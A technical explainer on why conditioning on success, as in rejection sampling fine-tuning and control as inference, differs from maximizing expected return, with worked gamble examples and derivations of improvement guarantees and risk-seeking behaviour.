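# Why conditioning on success differs from maximizing expected return

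## Acting on a prediction of success

Success conditioning is a way of choosing actions using a model that predicts behaviour. The model learns from records of past attempts at a task. To make a decision, a system gives the model the added information that the current attempt will end well, then carries out whatever action the model predicts. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, summarizes the method as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards, usually aims instead to find the way of acting that gives the best results on average. The two approaches often pick the same action, but they can pick opposite ones even when the model predicts perfectly and has unlimited records to learn from.

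Part of the appeal of acting on a prediction of success is that it uses supervised learning, which trains a model to reproduce the recorded output for each input. Supervised learning tends to be stable and to improve steadily with more data and computing power, while the results of reinforcement learning with large neural networks depend heavily on settings and are hard to replicate. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) give this contrast as the reason researchers wanted to solve decision problems by prediction alone.

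A predictive model can easily be turned into something that acts. A model that can predict a chess grandmaster's moves can also play chess if someone makes the predicted moves on a board. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, use this example to distinguish a predictive model, which learns from a fixed set of data, from an agent, which acts in the world. They also point out that a prediction conditioned on success describes what successful players in the records did, and that acting on it does not necessarily give the best chance of success.

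### States, actions and returns

The standard vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices made in sequence. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates it with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. At each step the agent, here the robot's control system, observes a state, which is whether the battery is high or low. It then chooses an action, which can be to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, if the battery is low, go back to recharge. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent's control, responds with a next state and a reward, which is always a single number. The reward is 1 for each can collected and −3 if the battery runs flat and people have to rescue the robot.

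The dynamics are the probabilities of the environment moving to each next state after an action. They are deterministic if every action has only one possible next state, and stochastic otherwise. The robot's dynamics are stochastic because, although recharging always leads to a high battery, searching on a low battery may leave it low or drain it, and the agent can't control which. A payoff that depends on a coin toss is also stochastic, with "won" and "lost" as the possible next states.

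A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Under a cautious policy, the robot might search whenever its battery is high and recharge whenever it is low. A riskier policy might have it keep searching on a low battery nine times out of ten.

An episode is one complete run of the task, such as one play of a game. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode, and a policy's expected return is its average return over all the chance events that may occur. Anyone who watches an episode can add up its return, but one episode is not enough to determine the policy's expected return, because a poor policy can get a high return by luck.

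Reinforcement learning normally ranks policies by expected return and calls the highest-ranking policy optimal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* supports this choice with the reward hypothesis, the idea that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of some reward signal. One can use expected return as a yardstick without fully accepting the hypothesis, but doing so means that any attitude to risk should be built into the rewards, where the designer can see it, rather than introduced by the method of choosing actions.

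### Which action came before success?

The records on which a predictor trains come from a behaviour policy. This may be a person, an earlier version of the same model or a mixture of many players. Success conditioning takes an outcome in those records and reasons back to the action. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an effect given its cause into the probability of the cause given the effect. Write $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Then

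$$P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \pi_0(a \mid s) \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}.$$

The left-hand side is the success-conditioned policy, the distribution of actions that the behaviour policy took in a state among episodes that ended in success. The fraction on the right is the rate of success after this action divided by the overall rate of success from the state. The action's probability is multiplied by this ratio, so it doubles if success was twice as common after the action as it was overall. An action that the behaviour policy never took keeps a probability of zero, however good it might be.

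Conditioning on a chosen target return instead of success gives the return-conditioned policy, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues write in the same form, as the behaviour policy times a ratio. A developer doesn't have to compute the ratio explicitly, and can instead keep only the successful episodes and train a model to predict the next action in them. Russo notes that the model that best predicts those actions is the success-conditioned policy.

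Maximizing expected return works in the opposite direction, from actions to returns. For each action, a maximizer averages the possible returns, good and bad, weighted by their probabilities, then takes the action with the highest average. How often an action was taken in the past matters only as a guide to how well its returns can be estimated from the data.

### A sure payment and a gamble

A very small task is enough to set the two methods against each other. The agent makes one choice per episode, and then chance acts. "Safe" pays 5 for certain. "Gamble" pays 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, an average of 1. The behaviour policy picks each half the time, so its expected return is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. The best policy always plays safe and averages 5. In 1,000 episodes of the behaviour policy, the typical counts are these:

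| Action | Episodes | Returned 10 | Returned 5 | Returned 0 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamble | 500 | 50 | 0 | 450 | 1 |

Now give the predictor a target return of 10, the highest in the records. Fifty episodes reached it, and the agent gambled in every one of them. Bayes' rule agrees:

$$P(\text{gamble} \mid \text{return } 10) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1.$$

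A system that acts on this prediction gambles every time and gets an average return of 1. The behaviour policy, which chose between the two actions with equal probability, averaged 3.

The prediction is correct, since every episode that returned 10 was a gamble. But an agent deciding whether to gamble needs the probability that a gamble will return 10, which is 0.1, and the prediction instead gives the probability that an episode returning 10 was a gamble, which is 1. Selecting episodes by their return hides this difference because it drops the 450 gambles that returned nothing and keeps the 50 that returned 10. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) traces the failure to missing episodes of this kind and shows, on a different gambling task, that more data does not fix it. This makes sense because a larger dataset goes through the same filter.

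Brandfonbrener and colleagues use nearly the same example in their theoretical analysis, in which an agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 − ε and a gamble that returns 1 with a small probability ε and 0 otherwise. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 never chooses the sure reward, which lowers its expected return by 1 − 2ε per episode. With ε at 0.1, the agent turns down a certain 0.9 for a gamble worth 0.1 on average.

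A lower target of 5 would have avoided the loss. The predictor in the running example would then play safe every time, because only "safe" ever returned 5. But whoever sets the target has to know that 5 is the highest average return any policy can achieve, even though the largest return in the records is 10.

Someone who owes 10 by this evening, and for whom 5 is as useless as nothing, is right to aim for 10 and should gamble. Their reward is 1 if they pay the debt and 0 if they don't, so gambling has an expected return of 0.1 and playing safe has an expected return of 0. The designer, however, wanted a high average amount of money and set a high target in the hope of getting it, but the action that can reach 10 is not the one with the highest average.

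### Four ways to depart from maximizing

The example shows that conditioning can go wrong, but it doesn't distinguish between several possible causes. The distinction matters because fixing one cause can leave another in place.

1. Conditioning reweights actions instead of choosing the best: if two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the behaviour policy picks them equally often, Russo calculates that one round of conditioning closes only 1% of the gap to the optimal policy.
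2. The measure of success may reward variance, since a high threshold counts how often an action's returns clear it and ignores how low the others fall.
3. Conditioning may treat luck, the part of a return due to the environment's chance events, as if the agent controlled it, although a policy that copies the actions of fortunate episodes "cannot re-create the luck", in Russo's words.
4. Conditioning assumes that later actions come from the old policy, as Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, point out, although the new policy will be making those choices.

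In the running example, the target of 10 introduces the effects of both variance and luck. The example does not show slow reweighting, because the evidence favors one action so strongly that all the probability moves to it at once. It also cannot show misjudgement of later actions, because each episode has only one choice.

In a deterministic environment, a sequence of actions that reached a certain return once will reach it again from the same starting point, so a high return is never due to luck. Conditioning on success can still fall short of maximizing return, because an action that can lead to the best return may have a poor record if the behaviour policy usually chose poor actions after it.

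### Where the practice is used

Planning as inference is the broadest name for assuming that a plan reached its goal and then inferring the actions. The label covers several calculations. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) compare them in *What type of inference is planning?* and conclude that the earlier kinds are adequate only where chance plays a small part. Levine (2018) gives the standard account of control as inference in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. This method finds a policy by assuming a good outcome and inferring the actions behind it. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a neural network that predicts actions from a desired return, supplied as a prompt.

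Language-model developers routinely use this recipe, which they call rejection sampling fine-tuning. The model attempts each problem several times, a checker accepts or rejects the attempts, and the model trains on the accepted ones. In *STaR* (2022), an early form, a model trained on its own step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer, then repeated the process. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a major reasoning model whose training included such a stage. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the resulting dataset had about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls the method standard for training language-model agents. In software repair, it means discarding every run whose patch fails the tests. *FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026)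 objects that even strong agents fail on a substantial fraction of tasks, and that they could have learned from the discarded runs. *WHALE* (2026) applies the method repeatedly, using the newly updated model to generate each batch of attempts.

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of one. The dynamics are deterministic because the chosen token is added to the text. Russo uses this fact to show that a model that only writes text does not face the problem of unrepeatable luck in intermediate steps. An agent that searches the web or negotiates with a customer does face it, because the replies it gets can vary between runs. Even when a model only writes text, the checker's verdict can be an imprecise measure of quality. On questions with only two possible answers, a guess is often right, and *STaR* reports that in such settings many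 poor rationales pass the filter and enter the training data.

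## Computing the policy when success is a yes-or-no event

The simplest kind of success to condition on is a yes-or-no event, such as a software patch passing its tests. Developers depend on this case, yet the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in its field, with no standard explanation of why it works so well. Russo explains much of why it does. If the yes-or-no event is what the designer really wants, exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, even where chance plays a large part, though the improvement may be very small.

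### A single decision

Write $V(s)$ for the behaviour policy's success rate from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ for its success rate when it takes action $a$ there and then carries on as usual. In this notation, Bayes' rule gives the success-conditioned policy as

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s) \times \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

If the task has only one decision, the new policy's success rate is the average of $Q$ under these new probabilities. That works out as

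$$\sum_a \pi_+(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) = \frac{\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)^2}{V(s)} = V(s) + \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{V(s)},$$

where $\text{Var}(Q)$ is the variance of the success rates across the behaviour policy's actions. A variance is never negative, so the success rate can't fall. It stays the same only if all the actions that the behaviour policy takes succeed equally often.

One update by conditioning on success can improve the policy very little. In Russo's example of a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines, the arms succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning moves the probabilities of pulling them from 0.5 each to 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so the update achieves 1% of the possible gain. More data would not help, because these probabilities are exact.

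Biologists use the same formula for natural selection, with a type's share of the population in place of the action's probability and its fitness relative to the average in place of the success ratio. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) describes this correspondence and its limits, one of which is that it holds only without mutation. Success conditioning has no equivalent of mutation, so an action that the behaviour policy never took keeps a probability of zero.

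### A sequence of decisions

When an episode has several decisions, $Q(s,a)$ is calculated as if the behaviour policy made the later choices, although the new policy will make them. The guarantee still holds despite this mismatch.

By the argument above, using the new policy for one decision and then returning to the behaviour policy is at least as good, from every state, as using the behaviour policy throughout. If the agent uses the new policy for two decisions, the same result applies to the second decision, whatever state the first one leads to. So two new decisions are at least as good as one, three are at least as good as two, and so on until the agent uses the new policy for every decision. Russo's proof uses this argument. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues had earlier derived the same formula in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) and shown that it improves on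 the behaviour policy for any one goal.

The proof also holds for stochastic dynamics. $Q(s,a)$ already averages over the random outcomes that follow the action, and comparing actions within the same state removes the effect of luck in reaching that state. The gambler in the running example did badly because "a return of 10" was not what its designer wanted, and Russo attributes the known failures of conditioning on very high returns to the same kind of mismatch.

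The proof requires the state to contain everything the behaviour policy used to choose actions. This can fail if the records mix several players, because earlier moves in an episode then carry information about who is playing and how the rest of the episode will go. Russo suggests treating the whole history as the state, which is practical with the neural networks used in language models.

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) extends the guarantee to rewards that arrive throughout an episode. It replaces both success rates in the formula with expected total future reward. The formula then no longer gives a conditional probability, because there is no single event to condition on. If rewards are never negative and the behaviour policy's expected total future reward is positive in every state, the update does not lower that expectation in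 any state. The paper also proves that repeated updates approach the best policy that uses only the original actions.

### How far the policy moves

The bandit gained so little because its two arms are nearly alike. Russo measures this with the action-influence, the variance of the success rates divided by the square of their average:

$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{V(s)^2}.$$

It is zero if the behaviour policy always takes the same action, and large if the policy's random choices strongly affect the outcome. For the bandit it is 0.005² / 0.5² = 0.0001.

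The amount by which a policy changes can be measured with the chi-squared divergence, which squares the change in each action's probability and divides it by the old probability:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \frac{\left(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s)\right)^2}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

Russo's central result is that three quantities are equal at every state:

$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_+(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) - V(s)}{V(s)} = \chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathcal{I}(s).$$

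The left term is the relative gain in success rate from letting the new policy make one decision, the middle term is the distance the policy has moved, and the right term is the action-influence. All three are 0.0001 in the bandit. They are equal because each action's probability changes by the same percentage that its success rate differs from the average. For example, an action that succeeds 10% more often than average becomes 10% more likely. When the new policy also makes all the later decisions, the relative gain is at least $\mathcal{I}(s)$.

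The same algebra shows which optimization problem the update solves. A trust-region method looks for the policy with the highest estimated gain among those within a set distance of the old one. The estimate, $L(\pi)$, adds up the one-decision gains at the states the behaviour policy visits, so it becomes unreliable if the new policy goes somewhere else. Russo proves that the success-conditioned policy is an exact solution to

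$$\max_\pi L(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \sum_s d^+(s)\,\mathcal{I}(s),$$

where $d^+(s)$ is the average number of visits to state $s$ in a successful episode. The proof treats each action's relative change in probability as one list of numbers and its relative advantage in success rate as another. The estimated gain is largest, for a given amount of squared change, when the two lists are proportional, and success conditioning makes them equal.

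In TRPO, a trust-region method, the developer chooses the permitted distance between the new policy and the old one. In success conditioning, the behaviour policy's record determines that distance, so a developer who wants a larger step has to change the behaviour policy or the definition of success.

The identity also gives a way to estimate the gain before deployment. Measuring the gain directly means running the new policy and checking new outcomes, which may take a lot of resources. Russo instead takes successful episodes held out from training, computes the chi-squared divergence between the old and new models at each state, sums it over each episode, and averages the sums. This requires both models' full action distributions at each state, not just the actions taken.

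A small total means that one round of conditioning could improve the policy only a little. A large total is harder to interpret, because the identity applies to the exact success-conditioned policy, and a badly trained model can change a lot without improving. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in large-scale training.

### Rare actions

Dividing by the old probability penalises moving towards actions that the behaviour policy seldom took. Suppose an action had probability δ under that policy. Russo shows that under a fixed limit on the chi-squared divergence, the action's new probability can be at most about the square root of δ, up to a constant. The usual comparison is KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. Under a fixed limit on the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one, the maximum is about 1/log(1/δ), which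 is much higher when δ is small.

For example, if the behaviour policy chose an action once in 10,000 times and both limits are 1, the chi-squared limit lets the action's probability rise to about 1%, while the KL limit lets it rise to about 16%.

These ceilings assume a fixed limit, but success conditioning sets its own, which can be very large. If an action taken once in 10,000 times is the only one that ever succeeds, every recorded success contains it, so the new policy always takes it and the action-influence is 9,999. If the rare action always succeeds but the others succeed half the time, conditioning only doubles its probability, to 2 in 10,000. The method is therefore slow to adopt a rare, excellent action when common actions work fairly well, which is usually the case for a model that is already competent.

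### Turning a return into a yes or no

Many tasks produce a graded score, which developers often convert to a yes-or-no result by setting a threshold. For example, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model for agents in the physical world whose training set includes generated answers only if their reward reaches a level set for the task and they pass other filters. A threshold on the return can replace the designer's objective with a different one.

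Russo's faithful label keeps the original objective. The developer scales returns to between 0 and 1, then marks each episode as a success with probability equal to its scaled return. An episode with a scaled return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of counting as a success. Under any policy, the success rate then equals the average scaled return. A policy that succeeds more often therefore has a higher expected return, so the guarantee about success rate also applies to expected return.

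In the running example, dividing returns by 10 gives each safe episode a 50% chance of counting as a success. A gamble that paid 10 always counts, and a gamble that paid nothing never does. In 1,000 episodes the typical counts are these:

| Action | Episodes | Successes | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 500 | 250 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Gamble | 500 | 50 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The agent now gambles one time in six, and its average return is 5/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 1 = 4.33. The behaviour policy averaged 3, and conditioning on a return of 10 lowered that to 1. The new average is 44% higher than the behaviour policy's, which matches the action-influence, (0.2 / 0.3)² = 0.44. The best policy would average 5, so one update has achieved two thirds of the possible improvement.

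The random labels are useful for the theory, but a developer can avoid them by training on every episode and weighting each one by its return. Reward-weighted regression is an older method of this kind. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that imitating successes matches this method when each state is labelled a success with probability equal to its reward.

However, the size of the update depends heavily on where the developer sets the zero point when scaling returns. Suppose every episode also paid a fixed bonus of 90, and the developer divided returns by 100. Safe would then score 0.95 and gamble an average of 0.91. The difference between them in money is unchanged, but the probability of gambling would fall only from 50% to 49%. The bonus would not affect a maximizer's choice. The faithful label still ensures that the update favors the action with the higher average return.

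### Several goals in one dataset

The guarantee compares the new policy with the policy that produced the data. This comparison can mislead when an agent pursues different goals in different episodes and the developer pools the records.

Suppose going left leads to place A 60% of the time and to place B 40% of the time, and going right does the reverse. An agent goes left 90% of the time when told to reach A and right 90% of the time when told to reach B, so it reaches the requested place 58% of the time. If the two requests are equally common, the agent goes left in half of the pooled episodes. Among the episodes that ended at A, it went left in 60%, so a policy that imitates them reaches A only 52% of the time. This is better than the pooled policy's 50%, as guaranteed, but worse than the 58% the agent achieved before training.

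Eysenbach and colleagues identified this averaging step and proved that repeating the procedure can make a policy worse each time. If only one goal matters, the developer can avoid the problem by collecting data with only that goal. In the example, imitating only the episodes where the agent was asked for A and reached it raises the success rate to 58.6%. For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second model to predict actions without the goal as an input. They divide the first model's prediction by the second's to recover the success ratio, then apply this ratio to the old policy for the requested goal.

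How much the correction helps depends on the data. On an existing set of goal-reaching tasks, it improved the median result by only 3%. On modified versions of the tasks, the median improvement was 149% when the mix of actions was lopsided and 62% when the mix of goals was. The ordinary method may have looked good on the original tasks because their data was close to uniform.

### Lucky states in the successful episodes

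So far we have assumed that the trained model reproduces the success-conditioned policy exactly. A real model makes errors, and where it makes them depends on which states are common in the training data. Successful episodes contain too many states that the agent reached by luck.

An agent walks through a door into one of two rooms. With probability 10% it enters a lucky room, where every action succeeds. Otherwise it enters an unlucky room, where one action succeeds 20% of the time and the other never does. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time, so it succeeds 10% of the time in the unlucky room and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the time overall.

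Conditioning on success works well here. All the successes in the unlucky room came from the useful action, so the new policy always takes it there, and the overall success rate rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%. But the lucky room supplies 0.10 / 0.19 = 53% of the successful episodes, even though the new policy enters it only 10% of the time. Every action succeeds in the lucky room, so more than half of the training data only trains the model to repeat its old behavior.

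| Room | Share of all episodes | Share of successful episodes | Share under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky | 10% | 53% | 10% |
| Unlucky | 90% | 47% | 90% |

A mistake in the unlucky room therefore costs less in training than it does in use. Russo's error bound allows for this. Write $\rho(\pi)$ for the overall success rate of a policy, $\hat\pi$ for the trained model, and Δ for its excess training loss, which measures how much worse it predicts the actions in a successful episode than the exact policy would. Then

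$$\left|\rho(\hat\pi) - \rho(\pi_+)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{M \Delta}{2}}, \qquad M = \max_s \frac{\text{visits to } s \text{ under } \pi_+}{\text{visits to } s \text{ in successful episodes}}.$$

Russo's main text gives the inverse of this ratio, but the proof requires the form used here. In the two-room case, the ratio is largest in the unlucky room, at 0.90 / 0.47, or about 1.9.

The bound is loose. If the trained model takes the useful action only 90% of the time in the unlucky room, its excess loss is about 0.05, and the bound permits a success rate up to 22 percentage points below that of the exact policy. The success rate actually falls by 1.8 points, from 28% to 26.2%. The bound is more useful for showing what makes training errors more harmful than for predicting how much they lower the success rate.

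Russo notes that $M$ equals 1 if the dynamics are deterministic. With no chance events between actions, the successful episodes follow the same distribution as those the new policy would generate, so the training data contains each state in the right proportion. Text generation is the leading example of a problem with deterministic dynamics.

This is true for a single prompt, but the imbalance returns when the training set has many prompts, because the prompt is a starting state that the model doesn't control. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and attempts both equally often. Nine tenths of its correct solutions will be to the easy problem, and $M$ will be 5. A model that fitted the data perfectly would be unaffected, but a real one has fewer correct solutions to learn from on the hard problem, where it most needs to improve.

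Giving every problem equal weight, however few solutions it has, removes this imbalance. For each problem, such a rule averages the changes to the model's parameters that would make each successful attempt more likely, counting only the successful attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this average is the direction that most quickly raises the logarithm of the success rate. Dividing the same sum by the number of all attempts gives the direction that most quickly raises the success rate itself, the usual aim of reinforcement learning.

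With the logarithm, raising the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100% on an easier one. In mathematical reasoning tests, a method based on this rule used repeated attempts up to 20 times more efficiently than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models.

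## Turning rewards into evidence, and why exact inference seeks risk

Under Russo's faithful label, an episode counts as a success with probability equal to its scaled return. Control as inference uses a different label, whose probability is the exponential of the reward. This simplifies the mathematics and causes no problems in deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, however, exact inference with this label can rank a gamble above a guaranteed reward several times larger than the gamble's average.

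### An invented observation

Levine starts from an ordinary Markov decision process and adds an optimality variable $\mathcal{O}_t$ at every step. This is an invented yes-or-no observation, and its probability of being "yes" is

$$p(\mathcal{O}_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t)).$$

Nobody observes this variable. It lets us include rewards in a calculation that otherwise uses only probabilities. The exponential works here because rewards add over an episode, while the probabilities of independent events multiply. The probability that every step's variable is "yes" is therefore the exponential of the return.

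A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. If the rewards have a maximum, the designer can subtract it from every reward. In episodes of fixed length, this lowers every return by the same amount and leaves the inferred policy unchanged.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) interprets the variable more literally, as an event the designer cares about, such as a car avoiding a collision. The reward is the logarithm of that event's probability, so exponentiating it recovers a real probability, which is reasonable to try to raise. The problem arises when the reward is an amount of something, such as money, and the designer wants a high average.

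Conditioning on "yes" at every step gives a distribution over trajectories, the complete sequences of states and actions in an episode:

$$p(\tau \mid \mathcal{O}_{1:T} = 1) \propto \left[ p(s_1) \prod_t \pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \right] \exp\left( \sum_t r(s_t, a_t) \right).$$

The bracket is the trajectory's probability under the behaviour policy, and the exponential reweights it by the return. Levine assumes a uniform behaviour policy, which loses no generality because the rewards can include any other preference among actions. If the dynamics are also deterministic, the bracket is the same for all feasible trajectories from a given starting state, so the one with the highest return is the most probable. With stochastic dynamics, a trajectory can have a high weight because of good actions or good luck, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

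### Working backwards from the last step

To turn this distribution into a policy, Levine computes backward messages, starting at the end of the episode. The message $\beta_t(s,a)$ is the probability that all the optimality variables from step $t$ onwards are "yes", if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the behaviour policy. It is the same kind of quantity as the success rate $Q(s,a)$ in success conditioning, with "optimal at every remaining step" as the definition of success. The messages satisfy

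$$\beta_t(s,a) = \exp(r(s,a)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \beta_{t+1}(s'), \qquad \beta_t(s) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \beta_t(s,a).$$

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior policy, the distribution of actions given optimality, as $\pi_0(a \mid s)\,\beta_t(s,a)/\beta_t(s)$.

The logarithms of the messages behave much like the values that reinforcement learning assigns to states and actions. Write $\tilde Q = \log \beta_t(s,a)$ and $\tilde V = \log \beta_t(s)$, with the tilde to distinguish them from success rates. The value of a state is then

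$$\tilde V(s) = \log \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s) \exp(\tilde Q(s,a)).$$

This is called a soft value because the formula is a smoothed maximum. When one action's $\tilde Q$ is far above the others, that action's term makes up almost the whole sum.

If an episode has only one step and the state and action determine the reward, then $\tilde Q$ equals the reward, and the policy ranks actions correctly. With equal prior probabilities, it chooses a certain reward of 5 over a certain reward of 1 with probability $e^5/(e^5 + e^1)$, or 98.2%.

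A further step requires a backup, a rule for valuing an action from the values of the states that may follow it. With deterministic dynamics, the messages give $\tilde Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \tilde V(s')$, which has the same form as the usual rule. With stochastic dynamics, they give

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \exp(\tilde V(s')).$$

This backup exponentiates the next values, averages the results and then takes the logarithm, whereas a maximizer of expected return would use the plain average. Levine calls the backup optimistic because one very good outcome can dominate the average even if most of the others are terrible.

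### The gamble at temperature 1

The running example needs a second step, because the decision to gamble doesn't fix the payoff. The agent first chooses an action, for no reward, and moves to a state that then pays 10, 5 or 0. The backup scores the two actions as

$$\tilde Q(\text{gamble}) = \log(0.1\,e^{10} + 0.9\,e^0) = 7.70, \qquad \tilde Q(\text{safe}) = \log e^5 = 5.$$

The posterior policy gambles with probability $e^{7.70}/(e^{7.70} + e^5)$, or 94%. Its average return is about 1.25, compared with 3 for the behaviour policy and 5 for always playing safe.

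Counting episodes shows where the preference for the gamble comes from. If we subtract 10 from every payoff, the exponentials become the probabilities that episodes are labelled optimal. Every win gets the label, as do about one safe payment in 148 and one loss in 22,000. In 1,000 episodes of the behaviour policy, all 50 winning gambles and about 3.4 of the 500 safe episodes are labelled optimal. Gambles therefore make up 94% of the episodes with that label.

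The guarantee for success conditioning still holds here. The share of episodes labelled optimal rises from 5.3% under the behaviour policy to 9.4% under the posterior policy. But the average return falls by more than half, because an episode with a return of 10 is 148 times as likely to be labelled optimal as one with a return of 5, though the return is only twice as large.

### A coin the agent cannot rig

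Conditioning on optimality changes the inferred dynamics as well as the actions. The posterior dynamics are

$$p(s' \mid s,a,\mathcal{O}=1) = \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)\exp(\tilde V(s'))}{\sum_{s''} p(s'' \mid s,a)\exp(\tilde V(s''))}.$$

For the gamble, this gives a winning probability of $0.1e^{10}/(0.1e^{10} + 0.9)$, or 0.9996. This accurately describes the gambles labelled optimal, nearly all of which won, but the next gamble still has a one in ten chance of winning.

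Levine attributes the risk-seeking to an assumption that the agent controls the dynamics as well as its actions, but is penalized for moving the dynamics away from the true ones. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025) formulate this as an exact optimization problem in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*. An imaginary agent chooses both a policy and transition probabilities, and incurs a KL penalty for moving either from its baseline. If the two penalties have equal weight, the solution is the posterior policy and the posterior dynamics.

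The imaginary agent raises the chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.9996, which makes the gamble worth almost exactly 10. Subtracting the KL divergence between the two sets of odds, 2.30, gives the gamble's score of 7.70. In a deterministic environment, the agent gains nothing by changing the odds, because the KL penalty for giving an impossible outcome any probability is infinite.

### Why cooling makes the error worse

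A designer can divide the rewards by a temperature $T$ before exponentiating them. Multiplying the logarithms of the messages by $T$ then turns the backup into

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + T \log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \exp(\tilde V(s')/T).$$

Scores are now in the same units as the rewards, and the policy weights each action by $\exp(\tilde Q/T)$. In a deterministic environment, lowering the temperature concentrates the policy on the action with the highest return. The table shows that with the gamble, lowering the temperature instead moves the policy away from the action with the highest average return. The last column replaces the gamble with a certain payment of 1, which is the gamble's average.

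| Temperature | Gamble's score | Probability of gambling | Average return | Probability of taking a certain 1 over a certain 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.59 | 42% | 3.34 | 40% |
| 4.55 | 2.68 | 37.5% | 3.50 | 29% |
| 2.28 | 5.00 | 50% | 3.00 | 15% |
| 1 | 7.70 | 94% | 1.25 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 8.85 | 99.95% | 1.00 | 0.03% |

The two actions score the same when $0.1x^2 + 0.9 = x$, where $x = e^{5/T}$. The solutions are $x = 9$ and $x = 1$. Since $x = 1$ corresponds to an infinite temperature, the ranking flips at $T = 5/\ln 9$, or about 2.28. Below that temperature, the policy favors the gamble.

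Lowering the temperature has this effect because the imaginary agent's penalty for changing the odds is the KL divergence multiplied by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the penalty for raising the chance of winning to near certainty is 1.15 instead of 2.30. As the temperature approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the gamble's score approaches its best possible payoff, 10, even if the chance of winning is one in a million.

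Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem either, because a high-temperature policy is close to the behaviour policy. On the example, this method averages at most 3.50 at any temperature, compared with 4.33 for one round of conditioning on the faithful label.

Changing the units has the same effect as changing the temperature. If the designer halves the unit of account, so that the same payoffs become 10 and 20, a policy at temperature 1 behaves as it did before at 0.5. With the exponential label, the units matter and the zero point does not, which is the reverse of the faithful label.

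### Exponential utility

Economists and control engineers know this attitude to risk as exponential utility. An agent with this utility ranks policies by the average of $\exp(R/T)$, where $R$ is the return. Converting that average back into units of reward gives the certainty equivalent, the sure payment that the agent would consider as good as the gamble:

$$T \log \mathbb{E}[\exp(R/T)].$$

This is the gamble's score in the table. At high temperatures, it is close to the average return plus the variance divided by $2T$, so higher variance raises the score. The gamble has an average return of 1 and a variance of 9, so at a temperature of 10 the approximation gives 1.45, while the exact score is 1.59.

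*Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues, 2021) describes the general form used in control engineering, where a parameter can be positive or negative. One sign makes the controller seek risk, the other makes it avoid risk, and values near zero recover the ordinary average. An optimality variable with an exponential label allows only the risk-seeking sign, because higher rewards have to make "optimal" more likely.

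*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) traces the difference between control as inference and maximizing expected return to the order of exponentiating and averaging. Control as inference exponentiates the return of each realized trajectory, then averages over chance. The paper's own method computes each deterministic policy's expected return first, then exponentiates it. In the running example, the paper's method gives gambling a weight of $e^1$ and safety a weight of $e^5$, so the agent gambles 1.8% of the time.

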